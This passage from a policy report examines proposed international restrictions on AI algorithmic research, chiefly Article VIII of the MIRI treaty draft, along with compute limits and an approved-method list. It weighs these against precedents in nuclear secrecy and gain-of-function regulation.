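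How much a limit weakens an idea also depends on where the limit is. Take the imaginary method from the last section, which breaks even at 10^20 FLOP and whose advantage then grows as fast as the transformer's:

| Largest permitted training run | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.6 times |
| 10^24 FLOP (the treaty's limit) | 13 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 48 times |

Under the treaty's limit, developers would lose part of the gain but still get a large one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total gain of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is well below the limit, so the limit would have left all of that gain available. A limit on training would do more to slow future ideas that need even larger runs.

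The main reply comes from Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write the treaty draft. He estimated how much compute went into the experiments behind each of the 36 innovations he studied. By his estimates, researchers could have developed about half of them under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nine needed negligible compute. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

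*Rethinking LLM Advancement* partly supports him. In experiments with small language models, improvements that don't depend on scale together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times, which is a little over a year of progress at the treaty's rate. The scale-dependent methods made the smallest models worse but matched the baseline as the models grew.

But Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, and most of the measured gain up to 2023 came from two, the transformer and the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The transformer would have passed his test easily, since its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips that were far slower than H100s. This is evidence against the claim in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by the *Rethinking LLM Advancement* team, that the largest advances needed a lot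 of compute to develop and validate. The claim may be true of validation, since the transformer's full value became clear only in much larger models. The 2022 rule supports the claim better. Chinchilla, the model that demonstrated the rule, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than GPT-2.

Barnett's method could be wrong in either direction. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed earlier failed attempts. A limit tight enough to prevent those attempts might have prevented some of the discoveries. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully. Both Barnett and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raise the possibility that the kind of innovations researchers make depends on which resources are plentiful. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large scale because they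 expected to have more compute each year. Under a limit, they might look for ideas that work with less compute, and such ideas would undermine the limit fastest.

A limit on compute also hinders research more over time if experiments keep growing. Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, had risen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

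A limit on compute probably achieves part of what a research ban would, and works best against the rare ideas that need very large runs. It does much less against ideas that save compute at every scale. This is a reason to base restrictions less on whether an idea is hailed as a breakthrough and more on whether it would let people do more with a small number of chips.

### Objections to research bans

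Some objections to restrictions would stand even if governments could identify every advance. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses several in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supports preparing to slow AI down and thinks opponents often avoid the question of what to do if survival requires it. But he also thinks a badly designed restriction could do more harm than good.

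His main worry is that international restrictions would concentrate power. The body that decides which work may go ahead would control a technology that everyone else had given up. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that a race to superintelligence would create more, because a handful of people might end up controlling the superintelligence.

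Carlsmith also worries about losing ground to authoritarian states. If one country stops work on an idea and another develops it, the first country loses the research and gets little benefit from stopping. In the example with 100 ideas, if researchers elsewhere soon found half of the stopped advances, V would halve and the threshold would double, to about 14 times what V would have been without rediscovery.

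Whether a country should race can depend on what its rival does. In an illustration by Carlsmith, which uses invented numbers, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% risk if its rival does. If both hold back, the risk is 10%. The country then has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but to wait if its rival waits. A ban may therefore make sense for several countries together even if it makes little sense for one alone, provided each can check on the others.

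A ban could also hinder work on making AI safe. Slowing down is usually meant to give safety researchers more time, but they need capable models to study and may want to use AI systems as assistants. They also sometimes need to change how a model works. A new training method might make a model both easier to control and more capable, and a rule that banned it for adding capability would also block the improvement in control. Carlsmith thinks a complete shutdown avoids this difficulty only by giving up the research. The decision rule therefore has to allow for the possibility that stopping an advance can reduce safety as well as improve it.

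He mentions two further risks. Restrictions that seem arbitrary could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. They could also build up an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that produces a sudden jump in capability when the restrictions end. A limit on compute alone seems more likely to create an overhang than one combined with a research ban, because researchers would keep collecting ideas that developers could apply all at once.

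A ban on research may be harder to enforce than this suggests. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Governments can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are hard to detect. Scher described the proposed mix of interviews, auditors, whistleblowers and intelligence work as a "kitchen sink approach" and said he was not sure it would work.

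It is also unclear, at least in the United States, whether a ban on AI research would survive a legal challenge, because the First Amendment protects speech. Since 1946 American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule on the principle. Scher says that a 1990s case about similar limits on publishing encryption software didn't set a strongly binding precedent either.

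He is optimistic about verification partly because few people are involved. He put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 to 2,000, and the total at perhaps 100,000 including hardware companies and others. But he added that this helps only while humans do most of the research. Once AI systems do it, inspectors would have to find out what people are asking those systems to work on, and permitted models could be doing banned research in a data centre with no known researchers present.

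## Choosing what to restrict and at what stage

A government can restrict an idea as soon as somebody describes it, or wait until someone wants to publish it or try it in a large training run. Waiting gives officials more evidence and makes a mistake less harmful, but the idea may spread in the meantime.

In the example with 4 advances and 28.5 duds, suppose that restricting the same ideas later does a tenth of the harm for each dud and brings half the benefit for each advance. These figures are invented. Late restriction then beats doing nothing if 2V is greater than 2.85K, which means V must be more than 1.4 times K, compared with 7.1 times for early restriction. Early restriction beats late restriction only if 4V − 28.5K is greater than 2V − 2.85K, or V is more than 12.8 times K. If V is between 1.4 and 12.8 times K, the government does best to wait and restrict the ideas later.

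### The wording of Article VIII

Article VIII of the MIRI treaty draft applies at the earliest stage. Scher and colleagues list four kinds of restricted research. The broadest, on algorithms, covers better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute developers need. The others are training methods that avoid monitored facilities or compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips.

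A technical body then sorts restricted research into two tiers. Researchers may continue Controlled research, but their governments monitor it and open it to review. Nobody may do Banned research, and member countries may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The draft contains no test for choosing between the tiers. The choice matters a great deal when an idea doesn't work, because researchers can still find that out in the Controlled tier, with some paperwork and less privacy, but a ban stops them from doing so.

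The body may redraw the boundaries when it gets new information or when a researcher asks. Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and no procedure for an appeal. The United States and China, the first members of the council that oversees the body, can each veto its decisions, so either could keep a mistaken ban in place. An emergency ban is easier to undo. The head of the body can impose one immediately, but it lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. (The draft's list of articles whose definitions the body may change leaves out Article VIII. This is probably an oversight, since Article VIII refers to the same procedure.)

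The notes to Article VIII describe a wider ban than the article itself. In the notes, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that "might" make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which includes nearly every machine learning paper that reports an improvement. The article's wording, "would significantly increase", requires forecasting how large the effect will be. Scher and colleagues would also consider adding other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

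Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They expect the body to update the categories as conditions change. They don't discuss what should happen when a restricted idea turns out to add no capability.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has wording closer to those notes. It restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capability or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI. An official applying this version wouldn't have to estimate the size of a gain, but would restrict many more duds and many small advances such as SwiGLU. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats the narrower wording, so MIRI seems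 to have kept it.

### Five abstracts on publication day

In this report's exercise, two hypothetical officials apply the narrower wording to five papers, using only the claims in each abstract at publication. The strict official restricts an idea only if the abstract claims a large effect on general-purpose AI, while the cautious one restricts it if such an effect is a reasonable guess.

| Paper | Strict official | Cautious official | What the wording leaves open |
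|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing machine (2014) | free | restricted | whether success on toy problems shows a "significant" increase in capability |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | free | restricted | whether to judge the measured gain or the prospect of automated design |
| Transformer (June 2017) | free | restricted | whether translation is a specific application |
| Capsule networks (October 2017) | free | free | whether recognising objects is a general capability |
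| Linformer (2020) | restricted | restricted | whether a large saving in one operation is a "dramatic" saving overall |

Linformer is the clearest case for restriction. Its abstract is about large language models, and it reports attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the input rather than the square of that length, with performance on par with the standard transformer. An official would probably call that dramatic. But the abstract doesn't give the saving for a whole model, which in BERT could be at most about a tenth of the arithmetic.

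The transformer abstract reported better translations from a model that trained in 3.5 days on eight chips, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the best earlier systems. That fits the clause about reducing compute. But Article VIII exempts research on specific applications that doesn't advance general capabilities, and machine translation looked like a specific application in June 2017. The strict official would therefore have allowed the transformer paper, the largest measured advance of the period.

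The other three are less clear. The neural Turing machine abstract claims to extend the capabilities of neural networks and isn't tied to any application, but it reports only preliminary results on tasks such as copying and sorting. The architecture search abstract describes a general method for designing networks, but its best image network was only 0.09 percentage points more accurate than a comparable earlier design and 1.05 times as fast. The capsule abstract claims a record on handwritten digits and better recognition of overlapping ones, but these results give little reason to expect more capable general-purpose AI. An official who had also read the newspaper coverage of capsules that autumn might have decided differently.

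The strict official restricts one dud but not the transformer. The cautious official restricts two duds, the transformer, and architecture search, which produced small gains. The wording in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could justify restricting all five ideas. In this exercise, whether an idea is restricted depends more on how an official interprets "significantly" than on whether the idea later worked.

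An inventor might also argue that a new architecture falls outside Article VIII because it isn't one of the "methods for training" the article covers. Scher and colleagues define a broader term that includes architectures, but Article VIII doesn't use it. The argument would probably fail, because their notes give the transformer as an example of the kind of innovation that worries them.

Five hand-picked papers can't show how often the wording would go wrong, and anyone who does the exercise today knows how the ideas turned out. Real officials could also ask for the full paper and its experiments. A fairer test would give officials a random set of old abstracts from a field they don't know, with the names removed, and compare their decisions with each other and with the outcomes.

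### A list of approved methods

The treaty draft's second check on new ideas applies to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only methods on the draft's AI Technique Whitelist, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing.

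The list reverses the burden of proof in Article VIII, which leaves an idea free unless it falls into a restricted category. With the list, no one may use an idea at this scale until the technical body has approved it. Scher and colleagues don't say what evidence would be enough to approve an idea. The most informative evidence about a new method would often come from a larger run, which the list forbids. The body can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that it considers safe, but the draft doesn't mention one for testing whether a method works.

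Leaving a dud off the list would restrict research on it much less than a ban would. The limit of 10^22 FLOP is about 250 times Barnett's estimate for all the experiments in the transformer paper, so researchers can learn a lot about an idea before they reach it. Most duds would never reach the limit, because few developers would pay for a large run of an idea that had disappointed in small ones. The list would mostly hold back modest improvements, and perhaps new methods for making models easier to control.

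Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a new method. For example, SwiGLU and GeGLU differ only in which smooth function they use. The body would spend much of its time on trivial changes if each variant needed its own approval, but if approval covered a whole family, a developer could introduce something important under an old name.

The list is also meant to expose violations. If a developer submits code that uses an unfamiliar method, inspectors have evidence that somebody has been doing restricted research. This works only if the list is strict, so loosening it to allow methods that add little capability would make violations harder to detect.

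MIRI's 2026 summary doesn't mention the list, but this is weak evidence of a change, because MIRI calls the summary very abbreviated and it still requires both inspectors to approve each run. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such list, and it lets a developer go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. A slow agency would therefore have to keep extending the deadline to block a run, whereas under the MIRI draft it could block one by doing nothing.

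### Later review, delayed publication and topic bans

Governments could also choose rules that depend less on forecasting what each new idea will do. The table compares these rules with the two parts of the MIRI draft.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | What a dud costs | How officials undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article VIII, Banned | treaty body, subject to vetoes | a forecast of the idea's effect | all further work on it | reclassify it, without new results to go on |
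| Article VIII, Controlled | treaty body, subject to vetoes | a forecast, then results | monitoring and review | release it when the results disappoint |
| Approved-method list | treaty body and inspectors | not specified | no runs above 10^22 FLOP | add it to the list |
| Review above a compute threshold | a licensing body | results of smaller experiments | almost nothing, unless somebody wants a large run | permit the run |
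| Delayed publication | an agency or a journal | a finished paper | later checks by outsiders | publish the paper |
| Topic ban | lawmakers or a treaty body | the danger of the whole topic | all work in the field | exempt the idea or lift the ban |

**Review above a compute threshold** would apply to an idea only when a developer wanted to use it in a large run. Of these rules, it would restrict the fewest ideas that turn out to add little capability, because most of them are abandoned before they would need review. No known experiment with capsule networks or neural Turing machines came close to 10^22 FLOP. Reviewers could also use a series of smaller experiments to check whether the gain was growing with scale.

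But such a review misses the ideas that most threaten a limit on compute. If a method cuts the compute needed tenfold at every scale, a developer can do with 10^21 FLOP what used to take 10^22, without triggering a review. The idea may also be public by the time anyone proposes a large run, so refusing permission in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere.

The rule also needs to define what counts as one run. The first architecture search for images trained 12,800 small networks, which officials could count as one run or as 12,800. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include large searches that update a model's parameters, so a developer couldn't easily avoid review by splitting a run into smaller ones.

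**Delayed publication** lets inventors keep working but temporarily withholds their results from others. US patent law already has a stricter version. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, government agencies can order patent applicants to keep an invention secret, and can even forbid them to use it. According to Scher and colleagues, agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography inventions.

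In AI, delaying publication would do little to slow the company that invented a method, and might help it by keeping the method from competitors. It would also delay the discovery that some methods add little. Li and Talwalkar could compare architecture search with random search, and ARC Prize could test the components of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because the inventors had published their work. Officials could reduce this problem by having independent researchers re-test a method in confidence during the delay.

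**A topic ban** frees officials from judging ideas one by one. Article VIII already treats the design of any more efficient AI chip as restricted research, however small the improvement. For algorithms, choosing the topic is the hard part. A 2020 ban on efficient attention would have stopped Linformer and Performer, which language models hardly used, but also the research that led to the sparse attention of 2025. Officials would also have had to decide whether the ban covered FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention exactly but faster.

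Important ideas can also come from topics nobody thinks are dangerous. It is hard to imagine a government in early 2017 banning research on machine translation, which produced the transformer a few months later.

### Nuclear secrets

The United States has restricted two other kinds of research before anyone had shown that a particular result was harmful. Scher and colleagues cite the older case, the 1946 "born secret" rule on nuclear information, as a precedent for Article VIII.

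The rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which defined its secret category, "restricted data", as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release information if it decided that publication would not harm national security. Congress therefore chose to restrict too much and let a regulator make exceptions. Private researchers could create restricted data by accident, and the penalties for disclosing it without permission included prison.

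The early rule was too strict for civilian use. In 1954, eight years after the first Act, Congress had to pass a new one to let private companies see some of the restricted data and develop a civilian nuclear industry. Today the National Nuclear Security Administration makes the everyday decisions about what is restricted. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical body to do the same for AI. They also say each country should have a secure way to report restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident.

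The precedent supports their proposal less well than it seems to. In 1946 everyone knew that atomic bombs worked, so officials only had to recognise that a calculation was about bomb design, without predicting whether it would matter. With a new machine learning method, the main uncertainty is whether it does anything useful. "Born secret" shows that a government can maintain a broad restriction for decades, but not that officials can pick out the important ideas in a field where most ideas fail.

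### Risky research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research in biology is a closer precedent for AI, because officials have to judge what an experiment might produce. This research changes a virus or other biological agent in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate how diseases might evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered virus could escape or be used as a weapon.

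On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) adopted a two-tier policy on gain-of-function research. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research is dangerous in this sense if it could seriously harm society and it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. An agency may fund research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome after an independent body has reviewed it and recommended going ahead.

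Researchers must first state in writing whether their project might fall into either tier. If it might, they and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to limit the risks. The independent body then aims to make its recommendation within ninety days. If researchers find during a project that it may have become dangerous, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

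Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, but the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Restricting AI research involves a similar choice between banning topics and predicting what each idea will do. Scientists disagree about the new policy's approach. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the review of borderline cases because no list can anticipate everything that biologists might do.

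Others think the policy covers too much. The American microbiologists' society objected that the broad categories would hinder work on infectious diseases and future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It would rather the government invest in safer laboratories and training. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry that the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

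Several provisions keep the policy from restricting too much research. The middle tier gives doubtful projects a way to go ahead, and agencies can request a faster review in a health emergency. Reviewers are supposed to weigh how the research might help produce new vaccines and treatments. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. A scientist may design a virus on a computer, but needs a review before using federal money to make one that could be dangerous. This exemption resembles a compute threshold in AI, since both leave early work unrestricted and apply the rule at a later, riskier step.

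As of October 2026, however, the middle tier has mostly not been put into practice. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, although CIDRAP gives mid-November as the planned date. Until they issue it and set up the review, an earlier suspension still applies to all potentially dangerous federally funded research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices from May and June 2025 about stopping such work, so some projects may have been on hold for more than a year. An AI treaty could have the same problem if its bans took effect before its technical body was ready to sort research into tiers.

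The incentives also favour restricting too much. Researchers risk their funding if they fail to report a dangerous project, while an unnecessary report takes only time. Each year the independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is harmless. These audits can find dangerous projects that researchers missed, but not harmless ones that the rules stopped. The body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should at least show how many of the projects it reviewed could go ahead.

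An AI regulator could also audit its bans by testing a random sample of the banned ideas. Repeating the Tencent re-test for one idea, with three runs of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens, would take sixteen H100s less than a day at half their peak speed. Over several years, the results would let the regulator estimate how many of the ideas it was banning added little capability, which it couldn't learn by waiting. Such tests would miss gains that appear only at larger scale, so a poor result would be a better reason to move an idea from Banned to Controlled than to stop monitoring it.
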